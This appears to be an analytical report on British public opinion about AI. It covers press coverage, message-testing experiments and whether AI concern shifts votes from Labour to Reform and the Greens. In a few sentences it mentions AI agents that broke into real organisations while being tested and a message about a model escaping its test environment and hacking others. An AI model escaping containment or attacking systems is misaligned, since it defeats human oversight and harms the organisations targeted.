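| Safety failures and limitations | 18.9% | AI pursuing its own goals, unreliable systems |
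| Misinformation | 18.4% | False or misleading answers |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% | Leaks of personal data |
| Human–computer interaction | 10.9% | Over-reliance, loss of autonomy |

Loss of control is counted under safety failures, a category that also includes chatbots that work badly, so it featured in at most about a fifth of these articles and probably far fewer. There is no separate figure for biological misuse, because weapons are in the same category as scams and propaganda. In a wider sample from 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk was a small part of the coverage, behind risks to society, legal rights, thinking skills and content safety.

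The Guardian supplied 38% of the articles in the British sample, the Telegraph 14%, the Independent 11% and the Times 9%. Figures for the whole sample can therefore hide large differences between outlets. If 48% of the Guardian's articles and 32% of everyone else's had dealt with malicious use, the share for the whole sample would still be 38%. The researchers also failed to retrieve most of the articles they had identified across the six countries in the study, partly because of paywalls.

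Allaham and colleagues compared left-leaning and right-leaning outlets only in the United States. For Britain, they cite the 2018 research, which found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics, investment and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination, bias and privacy. They also cite a 2023 study of British headlines that found no evidence of strong polarisation. Leotescu (2026), in *Media Representations of AI*, studied only two months of coverage by a single publicly funded outlet, so the study can't show how the left-wing and right-wing press differ.

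Public concern only partly follows the pattern of coverage. The press covered malicious use most, and deepfakes, one of its main tools, were the public's top concern in the UK AI Compass. But privacy ranked second among the public's concerns despite being second from last in press coverage. Some people may worry about privacy because of their own experience, such as seeing advertisements that seem to draw on too much information about them. The comparison is rough because the latest articles predate the survey by more than a year and the two lists of risks differ.

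### Whether the media cause the concern

If people who use a certain news source are more worried about AI, the coverage may have changed their minds. They may also have chosen a source that suited views they already held, or their age and education may have influenced both their news habits and their concern.

Some people think the media make them worry. In one of Stone's focus groups, a man he calls Gary complained that AI pushes media at people "so that we always have the worst outcome in our minds". American evidence gives a reason to doubt that alarming coverage is enough to make people worry. In the examples Allaham and colleagues picked out, right-leaning American outlets writing about AI safety concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable chatbots. Yet between 2023 and 2026, fear that AI could end humanity grew among liberals but not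 conservatives. This is a loose test, because the strongly right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles and many conservatives don't read them.

There is better evidence that people choose news to suit themselves. More in Common has sorted the British public into groups by their values. Progressive Activists seek out the Guardian, the BBC and political podcasts. The Incrementalist Left trust the BBC and Sky News but switch off when the news gets depressing. Sceptical Scrollers mostly prefer entertainment and think that most outlets are trying to manipulate them. If people who are suspicious of powerful institutions avoid mainstream news and distrust AI companies, their news habits and their concern about AI will be linked even if neither caused the other.

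Age alone could also produce a link between watching television news and concern about AI. In the UK AI Compass, 78% of over-55s were concerned about AI, which implies that about 63% of younger adults were, if over-55s are 40% of the adult population. If half of the over-55s and a quarter of younger adults watched television news every day, and watching it had no effect on concern, about 72% of daily viewers would still be concerned, compared with 68% of everyone else. That four-point gap would be due entirely to age, and comparing people of the same age would remove it.

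Separating media effects from people's choice of media requires interviewing the same people at least twice. Researchers could then estimate two equations:

later concern = a × (earlier concern) + b × (earlier news source) + age, education and other traits

later news source = c × (earlier news source) + d × (earlier concern) + age, education and other traits

If coverage changes how worried people are, b should differ from zero, because users of a source will become more or less worried than similar non-users who started out equally worried. If worried people seek out particular sources, d should differ from zero, and both can happen at once. The estimates can still be wrong if something else changes between interviews. For example, a person who loses her job may start watching more news and also start worrying about AI. An outlet that suddenly changed its coverage would allow a better test,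 because its regular readers would not have chosen it for the new coverage.

Little British evidence on AI follows the same people over time. The UK AI Compass interviewed people only once, and the ONS series uses different samples. But YouGov could re-interview the people who took part in the UK AI Compass. One more round would be enough to study television news and social media, while newspapers would need two because the first survey had no questions about them.

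Experiments avoid the problem that people choose their own news by randomly assigning what they see. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to most of their 10,800 participants, who included people in Britain. In the American studies, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. But reading five headlines in a survey is very different from reading the same newspaper for ten years. Such experiments also don't show how coverage affects the attention and money that institutions give to each risk, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). To test the effect of regular reading, researchers could give randomly chosen people a free newspaper subscription and compare their concern with everyone else's several months later.

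## Experiments with question wording and political messages

In the UK AI Compass, 53% of people called it extremely or very important for Britain to develop its own AI. The share was 63% when the question mentioned relying on the United States. Each respondent saw one version at random, so this ten-point gap is better evidence of cause and effect than a gap between parties or regions.

A crossbreak compares groups of people who already differ in many ways. If Green supporters care less than Labour supporters about British AI, the reason could be their politics, their age or their education. In a split-sample experiment, respondents see different wordings at random, so each version goes to roughly the same mix of ages, party supporters and unmeasured traits such as general caution. A gap in answers too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the wording.

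An experiment on question wording can give a sound result even if its sample is unbalanced. The UK AI Compass probably has too many Labour voters, but their share is about the same among the people who saw each version, so they can't create a gap between versions. They would distort the result only if they reacted to the wording differently from other people. Party support isn't randomly assigned, however, so if Green supporters react more strongly than Reform supporters, the experiment can't show whether party is the reason.

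### Naming America or China

Stone split the sample into three groups. The first was asked a neutral question about how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. The second group's question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third group's added "before China does". In the third group, 55% said it was extremely or very important.

About 925 people saw each version. With the survey's design effect of 2.1, the margin of error on the difference in results between two versions is just under seven points. The ten-point effect of naming the United States is very probably real, but the two-point effect of naming China could easily be due to chance.

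The margins are wider for party groups, whose sizes in the table are approximate.

| Group | People per version | Neutral | US named | China named | Margin on a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 925 | 53% | 63% | 55% | ±7 |
| Voted Labour in 2024 | 305 | 60% | 69% | 60% | ±11 |
| Voted Conservative in 2024 | 136 | 59% | 69% | 70% | ±16 |
| Voted Reform in 2024 | 120 | 50% | 64% | 70% | ±18 |
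| Voted Green in 2024 | 55 | 39% | 59% | 31% | ±27 |
| Reform supporters, late 2025 | 213 | 53% | 57% | 69% | ±13 |
| Green supporters, late 2025 | 148 | 37% | 57% | 34% | ±16 |

Stone highlights the 2024 Green voters, whose figure rose by 20 points when the question named the United States and fell by eight when it named China. Both changes are within the margin of error for such a small group. The evidence is firmer for the larger group that supported the Greens in late 2025, because the same 20-point rise exceeds that group's margin of error of 16 points. Naming China seems to have made Reform supporters care more.

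There is no good evidence for Stone's further claim that naming the wrong country "backfires". The falls of eight points among Green voters and three among Green supporters are both well within the margin of error. Even the difference between Reform and Green supporters' reactions to China is uncertain, because the 19-point gap (+16 against −3) has a margin of error of about 21 points.

Stone also argues that naming China polarises the public, which would require growth at both ends of the scale. The share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, slightly more than chance would normally produce. But the share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%, which is within the margin of error of about four points.

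The added words may have changed the meaning of the question without changing anyone's opinion. The neutral question is whether Britain should have its own AI, and the American version is whether Britain should have it instead of depending on another country. A person could answer the two differently without being inconsistent. A high score also doesn't necessarily indicate concern about AI, since someone excited about the technology may be especially keen for Britain to build it.

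One of Stone's later charts, titled as a question about strong AI laws, is probably mislabelled and shows the same answers as the chart about building AI in Britain. In both charts, for example, 23%, 45% and 36% of Alarmed Populists answered "extremely important" to the three versions of the question. "Strong laws to regulate AI before China does" would also be an odd thing to ask about. The experiment is therefore evidence about views on building AI in Britain, not on regulating it.

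### Tests without a comparison group

The America and China experiment is useful because it compares random groups, but some of the other comparisons that Stone calls A/B tests do not. Instead, respondents answered six policy questions twice. The more protective option's lead grew on all six, by between four and ten points. On copyright, it grew from 42 points to 52. Stone's chapters differ on what respondents saw in between. In one, Stone mentions information about how favourably people view AI companies, and in another, the America and China experiment.

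All respondents seem to have seen the material, whatever it was, so there is no control group to show how answers would have changed without it. The share who were unsure fell on every issue, perhaps only because people had longer to think.

The survey also found that "US AI technology companies" had a net favourability of −33, compared with −24 for "AI technology companies". People apparently rated both labels in the same list, so some may have given the American companies a lower rating because they were comparing the two.

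In another test, people chose between supporting innovators and reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations. The billionaires were accused of using AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages in the "wealth" version, and of using it to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives" in the "takeover" version. Stone writes that "takeover" did slightly better among the most populist mindsets, but in his chart, Alarmed Populists chose to rein in billionaires more often in the wealth version (91%) than in the takeover version (85%).

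Average support across the six mindsets, weighted by size, was about 64% for both versions, so neither was clearly more popular. The figure of 63.5% in favour of reining in billionaires across the whole sample probably comes from the wealth version. If so, the question respondents saw mentioned AI, which Stone's shortened wording leaves out.

The takeover in this test is by billionaires, so the result can't show how people respond to warnings that humans could lose control of AI.

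### The dial test

Stone's team also played respondents five recorded messages in random order. As they listened, respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each message. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least every two seconds. After each message, they gave it a separate rating.

The average while listening in this table comes from Stone's figures for the six mindsets, weighted by their size.

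| Message | What it proposed | Average while listening | At the end | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61 | about 74 | 75 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 60 | 72 | 73 |
| Workers | A say for workers and unions | 59 | 69 | 72 |
| Long-term risk | Human control of AI, with safeguards built now | 54 | 66 | 70 |
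| Innovation and growth | A pro-innovation approach with rules based on risk | 65 | 69 | 67 |

The innovation message got the best response while people were listening but the worst afterwards. It was the only message that Conservative voters rated higher than Labour voters did (71.5 against 69.1), and men rated it higher than women did. Green voters gave it 59.3, which is above the 50 that Stone treats as neutral, although he says they "actively disliked" it.

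The slider shows which words people reacted to. Scores for the copyright message jumped by 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". Scores for the regulator message rose by between 11 and 18 points in every mindset at the proposal to let a regulator switch off unsafe systems. Scores for the workers message rose quickly during its patriotic opening, then fell below 50 in two mindsets at the claim that global corporations want to replace British workers.

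In the focus groups, that patriotic opening annoyed some of the people it was meant to persuade. Five of nine participants in one professional group rejected it, and a council officer from Birmingham said the message was written "about us", not for them. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the policy but replacing the patriotic language with references to workers in call centres, hospitals and warehouses.

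The long-term-risk message had the lowest score throughout the recording but gained the most afterwards. Its final rating was 16 points above its average during the recording, compared with 13 to 15 points for the other three messages about protection. Part of that gain comes from the method, because every slider started at 50 and the average includes the seconds before people had reacted. The message gained about four points when measured from the end of the recording.

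Stone also reports that the score for this message briefly fell to 49.7 after the message ended. It is hard to see why people would lower their score by 16 points within moments and then rate the message at 70. The slider returning towards its starting point or a change of mind could explain the drop, but Stone doesn't discuss the slider explanation.

A low score can also mean that people dislike what a message describes. Stone interprets the dip for the workers message this way, as opposition to job losses, but he interprets low scores for the long-term message as a failure to engage people. Listeners who find the prospect of runaway AI unpleasant might also move the slider down, and the rise afterwards fits that explanation.

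Everyone rated all five messages, and nobody answered the policy questions without hearing a message first. The test therefore shows which messages people preferred, but not whether any of them changed people's views on AI or regulation.

### Whether one message can show that catastrophic-risk appeals fail

The long-term message differed from the copyright message in its topic, its proposal and its phrasing. Any of these could have caused the five-point difference in their ratings. In simple terms:

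score = effect of the topic + effect of the wording + effect of the proposal

Because the test used only one message per topic, no analysis of the results can separate the three. A copyright message without the word "robbery" might have scored lower, and a message about runaway AI with an equally memorable line might have scored higher. None of the five messages was specifically about biological misuse, so the test didn't measure how people respond to warnings about it.

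The scores are not evidence that people rejected the long-term message. Alarmed Populists gave it 77, higher than the national rating for any of the five messages. The popular regulator message also offered someone with the power to switch AI off, which a person worried about losing control of it would want.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used three messages for each of six themes. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. The simplest way to score a message is:

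score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last. Testing three messages on existential risk gives better evidence about that theme than Stone's single message, because one message can skew a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real lowered the average sharply. People chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling.

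The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. A warning that someone could use AI to make such a weapon may therefore appeal to different people from a warning about human extinction.

However, MaxDiff always ranks some message last, even if every message would persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make respondents likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but didn't measure whether anyone acted. They also argue that thoughts of death make people defensive and that people underestimate exponential growth. Either could explain the low ranking, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

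Both tests are also partly out of date. Stone's survey ended in December 2025, before the AI break-ins of summer 2026 and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Speakers who warn about runaway AI no longer have to ask people to imagine it, because they can describe AI agents that attacked real organisations while being tested.

American dial tests run after the first of those break-ins are more encouraging for such warnings. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with both men and women and with both liberals and conservatives. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an AI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. The tests were small focus groups in another country, so the sequence is promising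 enough to test in Britain, but the result shouldn't be relied on yet.

That experiment would need several messages on each topic and a control group, whose members answer the same questions without hearing a message. The number of people needed for each message is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² × design effect

Here p is the share giving a particular answer, d is the smallest effect worth detecting, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect an effect of five percentage points when p is 0.5, each group needs about 1,570 people, or about 3,300 after allowing for the UK AI Compass's design effect. Combining the answers for several messages on one topic would reduce the number of people needed for each message.

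### Headlines about extinction

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024. They randomly assigned people either to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

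The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 in Britain and 1,500 in the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All three used volunteers from an online research platform, balanced by sex and ideology, rather than random samples of the population.

A few minutes of reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale in the third experiment. The second experiment didn't include this measure, so the main evidence that such headlines increase worry about catastrophe is American.

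The results were mixed on whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The estimate in the third experiment was instead a rise of 0.11, with plausible values from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely among American participants, but the one study that included British people is less conclusive. Even in that study, readers may have thought biased software looked less serious beside human extinction without becoming less willing to do something about it.

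In the third experiment, which has the fullest published comparison, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich news release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". For campaigners, the more useful finding is that warnings about catastrophe can make people take it more seriously without distracting them from jobs or misinformation, at least in the short term.

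### A British test with a control group

Unlike the dial test, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) used a randomised experiment. In February 2026 the polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,004 UK adults for Teneo, a communications consultancy. A random sixth read nothing, and the others each read one of five arguments in favour of AI, of about 125 to 150 words. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

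| What people read | Support for increasing use of AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI can be developed and used safely | 45% |

Only the public services argument had a statistically significant effect. The effect was 11 points, with a margin of error of about eight points, and would remain significant after correcting for testing five arguments. But this argument wasn't clearly more effective than the one about everyday life, because the four-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Teneo's claim that "only one argument really changed minds" is therefore too strong.

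People who liked the public services argument talked mostly about the NHS, especially shorter waits and less paperwork for staff. Among Labour, Conservative and Reform voters and people who hadn't voted, support was higher in those who read the argument than in the control group, although these subgroups were small.

The safety argument described strong safeguards, testing and human responsibility for major decisions. Readers rated it among the most believable and relevant of the five, yet their support for AI was no higher than in the control group, so high ratings alone don't show that a message persuades people. The messages that people rated highly in Stone's dial test may also have changed few minds, but the test had no control group to check this.

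Teneo asked people which of six drawbacks of AI was the most important. The most common answer, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than regulation and could do large-scale or irreversible harm. Fraud and abuse came next with 22%, followed by the loss of middle-income jobs with 15% and damage to the creative industries with 13%. Teneo didn't test whether warnings make people more worried.

That order differs greatly from Stone's, in which copyright came first and long-term risk fourth. Teneo's argument mentioned irreversible harm but not human extinction, and people compared short texts instead of rating recordings. Still, its result suggests that the British public has some interest in warnings about AI getting out of control. Many of the 102 MPs Teneo surveyed also thought such warnings would persuade their colleagues. When asked which drawback would be most persuasive to MPs, 29%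 chose unpredictable harms and 31% chose fraud and abuse.

All these tests showed a message to people who had agreed to take part, whereas most voters can ignore a leaflet or skip a video. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) make a related criticism of research on persuasion by AI, which mostly measures changes in attitude after forced exposure. Their experiment in Britain and the United States examines whether people regard campaigning through AI as legitimate.

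### Advice for politicians and campaigners

Stone recommends a message built from values, a villain and a vision. His value is that technology should work for ordinary people, his villain is a handful of American technology billionaires, and his vision is strong rules from an independent regulator. He advises communicators to name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a remedy. He also advises them to avoid talking mainly about innovation or distant risks, and never to present AI itself as the actor.

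The dial test gives this advice some support, as the copyright and regulator messages, which made specific proposals, received the highest ratings. The public also viewed independent regulators more favourably than the AI Security Institute (net favourability of +26 compared with −8), which supports Stone's suggestion to talk about an "independent watchdog".

Stone calls the combination of actor, harm and remedy the "single strongest predictor" of success, but five messages are too few to establish that. He says that only the innovation message lacked the values, villain and vision structure. If so, the long-term message had it and still came fourth. Elsewhere, though, he attributes that message's weak result to the lack of a named actor and a concrete harm. A researcher could test the claim better by writing several versions of the same message, with and without a villain, and assigning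 them at random.

Some of his own suggested lines break the rule about never making AI the actor, such as "AI is why your insurance premium went up" and "AI is why your CV never got seen". These lines may work well, and they would be useful for testing the rule.

For digital sovereignty, meaning British control over the technology the country depends on, he recommends talking about dependence on America rather than competition with China. The national experiment supports this recommendation but much less of his advice about individual parties. It gives no direct evidence for his claim that the message about dependence on America also works in marginal seats, where the nine-point rise has a margin of error of about 16 points.

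In the Tony Blair Institute's report, Gilbert and Zandermann instead recommend that political leaders talk about specific uses of AI that people can relate to, such as quicker medical appointments and shorter commutes. They want to make people more willing to adopt AI, while Stone wants to build support for regulating it. They also write that marketing and persuasion alone won't build trust, and that the government should test AI services properly and improve those that don't help.

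People in surveys were more positive about well-defined uses of AI, such as assessing cancer risk, and weekly users are more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Neither finding shows that hearing about a use changes anyone's mind. People may approve of using AI to assess cancer risk, for example, without becoming more positive about AI in general.

Stone argues that his dial test counts against the institute's advice, because the innovation message was the closest to a message about benefits and had the lowest rating. But that message was about making Britain a leader in trusted AI, rather than a concrete benefit such as a quicker doctor's appointment. Teneo's experiment tests the advice more directly. The argument about public services raised support for AI by 11 points, while the argument about Britain's global success, which resembles Stone's innovation message, had no clear effect.

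Politicians who want to build support for using AI in Britain have good reason to talk about NHS waiting times. This advice has the strongest evidence because Teneo's test included a control group. Politicians who want support for AI laws can reasonably start with a regulator that has the power to switch off unsafe systems, although most people already want such laws and no test has shown that this message increases support. A minister could pursue both aims by promising shorter waits and a stronger regulator.

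The evidence for Stone's advice to avoid talking about long-term risk is weaker. His test and the American ranking suggest that an abstract warning about extinction is a poor way to open a message to a general audience, but they don't show that people dismiss a warning tied to a recent incident and a specific remedy. There is even less evidence about messages on biological misuse, so campaigners should test these separately from messages about runaway AI. Professional instinct is a poor substitute for testing. When Teneo asked 502 people who work in technology which of its five arguments would persuade the public, 21% picked the one about public services, about what guessing would produce.

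## Does concern about AI change votes?

In late 2025, people who had left Labour were more worried about AI than people who had stayed. Stone concludes that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map", but his survey doesn't show that the worry made anyone leave. His theory of why some former Labour voters chose Reform UK and others the Greens also conflicts with several of his figures.

The theory starts from the fact that people leaving Labour are more worried about AI. Stone adds that worry is about equally common across the country, so something else must explain why Reform gains more in one region and the Greens in another. He thinks the explanation is trust, with worried people who have given up on the government going to Reform and those who think the state can still act going to the Greens.

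### Whether the people who left were more worried

| 2024 Labour voters, late 2025 | Concerned about AI | Excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Still supported Labour | 58% | 32% |
| Had moved to Reform UK | 74% | 18% |
| Had moved to the Greens | 79% | 13% |

About 400 people in the sample had stayed with Labour. Stone doesn't say how many had moved to the Greens or to Reform. If the numbers were 180 and 90, the margin of error would be about 11 points on the Green gap and 15 on the Reform gap, after allowing for the design effect. The 21-point gap for the Greens is therefore very probably real, while the 16-point gap for Reform is less certain.

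Voters who stayed with Labour differed more from the national average than those who moved to Reform. Nationally, 69% were concerned about AI. Concern was five points higher among those who moved to Reform and 11 points lower among those who stayed. Labour's remaining supporters included more men and more people from ethnic minorities, two groups that worry less about AI. They also liked a government that was promoting the technology. Some may have worried less because they trusted Labour to handle AI, in which case loyalty reduced their concern, rather than low concern keeping them loyal.

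Voters who moved to the Greens were the most worried of the three groups, and age doesn't explain the gap. The Greens are more popular among young people, who worry less about AI on average. *Who supports Reform?* (Curtice, Morton and Swan, 2026) found that among people who named a party, 23% of those aged 18 to 34 supported the Greens, compared with 5% of those aged 55 and over. Political values, such as suspicion of large companies, could have led these voters both to worry about AI and to move to the Greens.

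By a rough calculation, worry about AI could explain at most about a quarter of Labour's losses. About 56% of Labour's 2024 voters had left. If 76% of those who left were worried about AI, in line with the two groups in the table, then 63% of worried Labour voters had left, compared with 42% of the others. Even if worry caused that whole difference, 42% of Labour's voters would have left without it, which is three-quarters of the actual losses. The real effect is probably much smaller, because worried people have other things in common that may explain part of the difference.

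### Changes by sex, region and seat

The table shows how party support changed between people's recalled 2024 vote and their voting intention in late 2025. These breakdowns appear to leave out people who said they wouldn't vote, so they don't average to the national changes (Labour down 19 points, Reform and the Greens up ten each).

| Group | Labour | Reform UK | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −12 | +15 | +11 |
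| Women | −21 | +12 | +15 |
| Marginal seats | −18 | +14 | +9 |
| Safe seats | −16 | +9 | +12 |
| Scotland | −20 | +21 | +3 |
| North West | −14 | +17 | +9 |
| East of England | −21 | +17 | +18 |
| Yorkshire | −20 | +15 | +19 |
| West Midlands | −21 | +15 | +12 |
| South East | −15 | +12 | +17 |
| East Midlands | −18 | +11 | +11 |
| London | −13 | +7 | +12 |
| Wales | −24 | +5 | +13 |

Labour's loss of support was nine points larger among women than among men, and 17% of women were undecided, compared with 5% of men. Stone suggests that the same anxiety about AI affected men's and women's voting intentions in different ways. But women were only ten points more likely than men to be concerned. If worried Labour voters were 21 points more likely to leave the party, as in the calculation above, women's greater concern would account for less than one point of the nine-point difference.

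Reform does better among men, who worry less about AI. YouGov's *How would Britain vote, two years since the 2024 election* (2026) put the party on 29% among men and 21% among women, close to the UK AI Compass figures of 31% and 23%. If worry about AI simply made people more likely to support Reform, we would expect the party to do better among women, though AI could still affect how some Reform voters vote.

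Reform does nine points better in marginal seats than in safe ones, but going by people's recalled votes, about four points of that gap already existed in 2024. Labour's losses differ by less than two points between the two kinds of seat, which is far too little to interpret.

Stone uses the regional changes to say where Labour's "defectors" went, but changes in party totals can't show that. Reform could gain 21 points in Scotland by attracting Conservatives and non-voters, while Labour's former supporters go elsewhere or become undecided. The British Election Study avoids this problem by tracking the same people over time. Nuffield College's *Can Labour take Reform UK's voters?* uses that study and finds that Labour's losses to Reform are small compared with its other losses. Reform has grown mainly by winning over Conservative voters.

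People's actual votes in May's English council elections followed the same pattern, according to YouGov's *Labour lost almost four times as many voters to the Greens* (2026). Among 2024 Labour voters who took part, 46% stayed with the party, 22% switched to the Greens and 6% switched to Reform. A third of 2024 Conservative voters who took part switched to Reform.

The campaign group 38 Degrees (2026) found a smaller imbalance in a broader comparison. For every ten voters Labour was losing to Reform or the Conservatives, it was losing 16 to the Greens, Liberal Democrats, Plaid Cymru or the SNP. In marginal seats that Labour had won from the Conservatives, it was losing 14 to those parties for every ten. An explanation of why worried Labour voters choose Reform therefore applies to a minority of the voters Labour lost.

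### Whether distrust leads to Reform

Diffusion lists four regions as evidence that distrust predicts Reform's gains.

| Region | No trust at all in the government on AI | Reform's gain | Description in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | +11 | "High Reform" |
| North East | 62% | +14 | "Moderate Reform" |
| Scotland | 51% | +21 | "highest Reform surge" |
| London | 34% | +7 | "Low Reform" |

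The descriptions don't match the numbers, since a gain of 11 points is called high and a gain of 14 moderate. Across all four regions, the correlation between distrust and Reform's gain is 0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. Without London it is −0.99, meaning that Reform gained most where distrust was lowest among the other three regions. Neither result means much with so few regions, since even with four a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The North East's distrust figure also comes from only about 110 people, so its margin of error is about 13 points.

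Stone's premise that worry is similar everywhere is roughly right for most of England, though less so for London and Scotland. But the premise weakens his argument, because if worry hardly varies between regions, regional figures can't show whether distrust redirects people's worry about AI or makes them more likely to vote Reform whatever they think of AI.

Stone also compares the six mindsets, and here the samples are larger.

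| Mindset | Trust the government on AI | No trust at all | Stone's label | Voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain Middle | 17% | 34% | None | Reform 34% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 10% | 46% | Moderate trust | Green 40% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 10% | 54% | Low trust | Reform 40% |
| Alarmed Populists | 3% | 78% | Low trust | Green 28%, Reform 25% |

Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists are equally likely to trust the government, but Stone labels one group's trust "moderate" and the other's "low". The share with no trust at all differs by eight points, which is within the margin of error of about nine. Trust therefore can't explain why the two groups support such different parties.

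The Alarmed Populists fit the theory even less well. They split almost evenly between Reform and the Greens, but the theory predicts a large Reform lead because almost all of them are worried and almost none trust the government. The Uncertain Middle lean towards Reform, although they trust the government more than any other group in the table does.

Stone could reply that what matters is whether people think the system can be fixed. He writes that Pragmatic Sceptics distrust the government but still believe in reform. He cites the political scientists Pippa Norris, who described "critical citizens" as dissatisfied with how democracy works but committed to it, and Cas Mudde, who studied populism, in which suspicion of elites is part of a person's political identity. The distinction is plausible, but Stone gives no survey figure for how many people in each mindset think the system can be fixed.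 If he infers the Pragmatic Sceptics' belief in reform partly from their support for the Greens, he can't use it to explain that support.

The survey's favourability ratings are a partial test of whether Pragmatic Sceptics have more faith in public oversight than Disengaged Traditionalists. Independent regulators had a net rating of +44 among Pragmatic Sceptics and +21 among Disengaged Traditionalists, which is consistent with that idea. The rating was lower still, at +13, among Alarmed Populists, who were less keen on Reform than the Disengaged Traditionalists were. Other gaps between Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists look more like ordinary political differences. Trade unions scored +45 and −10 among the two groups respectively, and the police scored +3 and +32.

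### How high AI ranks as an issue

When the UK AI Compass asked which issues mattered most, 29% chose the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. The share choosing AI was in the low single digits, so very few of the 69% who were concerned about AI put it first.

The exact percentages depend on how many answers people can give. YouGov (2026) let people pick up to three issues in January, and 54% chose the cost of living. The share was 67% among Green supporters, 50% among Reform supporters and 49% among Labour supporters. Many supporters of the parties gaining from Labour were worried about the cost of living.

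Stone argues that AI affects voters through these other issues. This claim is difficult to test, because almost any economic worry could then count as a worry about AI. A person who leaves Labour because her rent has gone up has changed her vote over AI only if she thinks AI raised her rent, or at least would have stayed if AI hadn't raised it.

Sharing NHS data is a more specific issue that might change votes. Among voters Labour was losing to the Greens, opponents of sharing anonymised records with companies outnumbered supporters by 19 points. The gap was eight points among those it was losing to Reform, while Labour's remaining supporters favoured sharing. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 27% of the public strongly against and 11% strongly in favour. But people can object to private companies using medical records without being worried about AI, and respondents weren't asked whether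 the issue had affected their vote.

An issue can affect votes even if voters rank it low, because people are poor judges of their own reasons. In YouGov's *A year after the 2024 election* (2025), only 7% of people who had left Labour gave dislike of its leaders as a top reason. Yet Starmer's net favourability was −27 among those who had left and +64 among those who had stayed, and Labour's support rose when it replaced him.

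### Money, immigration and political values

People who are struggling financially may worry about AI and also turn against the government, without either attitude causing the other. Someone with no savings has more to fear from losing a job to AI, and more reason to be angry about the economy. YouGov found in 2026 that 51% of loyal Labour voters described themselves as financially comfortable, compared with 36% of those who had moved to the Greens and 32% of those who had moved to Reform.

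The best evidence on how economic insecurity affects votes comes from a British panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Economic security as Labour's electoral foundation* surveyed about 8,000 people in each of three rounds between March 2024 and April 2025, and about 4,500 took part in all three. Among people who thought immigration was too high, the economically insecure were more likely to switch to Reform. This resembles Stone's theory, in that one attitude changes how another affects votes, but the attitudes are about money and immigration rather than AI.

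Immigration is also a central issue for the voters Reform took from the Conservatives. YouGov surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that 26% of 2024 Conservative voters had moved to Reform. It names immigration as a main reason for the Conservatives' losses. Curtice and colleagues report that 75% of Reform supporters think migrants undermine British culture, compared with 35% of the public.

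NatCen's *Support for Reform is much more than a protest vote* (2026) compares discontent with political values as explanations of Reform's support. The party drew support from 23% of people struggling on their income and 15% of those living comfortably, a gap of eight points. Among the most authoritarian third of the public, on the scale that Sippy and colleagues also used, 34% supported Reform, compared with 5% of the most libertarian third, a gap of 29 points. The paper concludes that ideology substantially explains the party's rise.

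Reform attracts distrustful people, as Stone says. In 2024, 68% of its supporters almost never trusted governments to put the country before their own party, compared with 46% of the public. But that distrust covers government in general, and voters' values better predict which protest party they will choose. In the most libertarian third, the Greens had 17% and Reform 5%. In the most authoritarian third, the Greens had only 3%.

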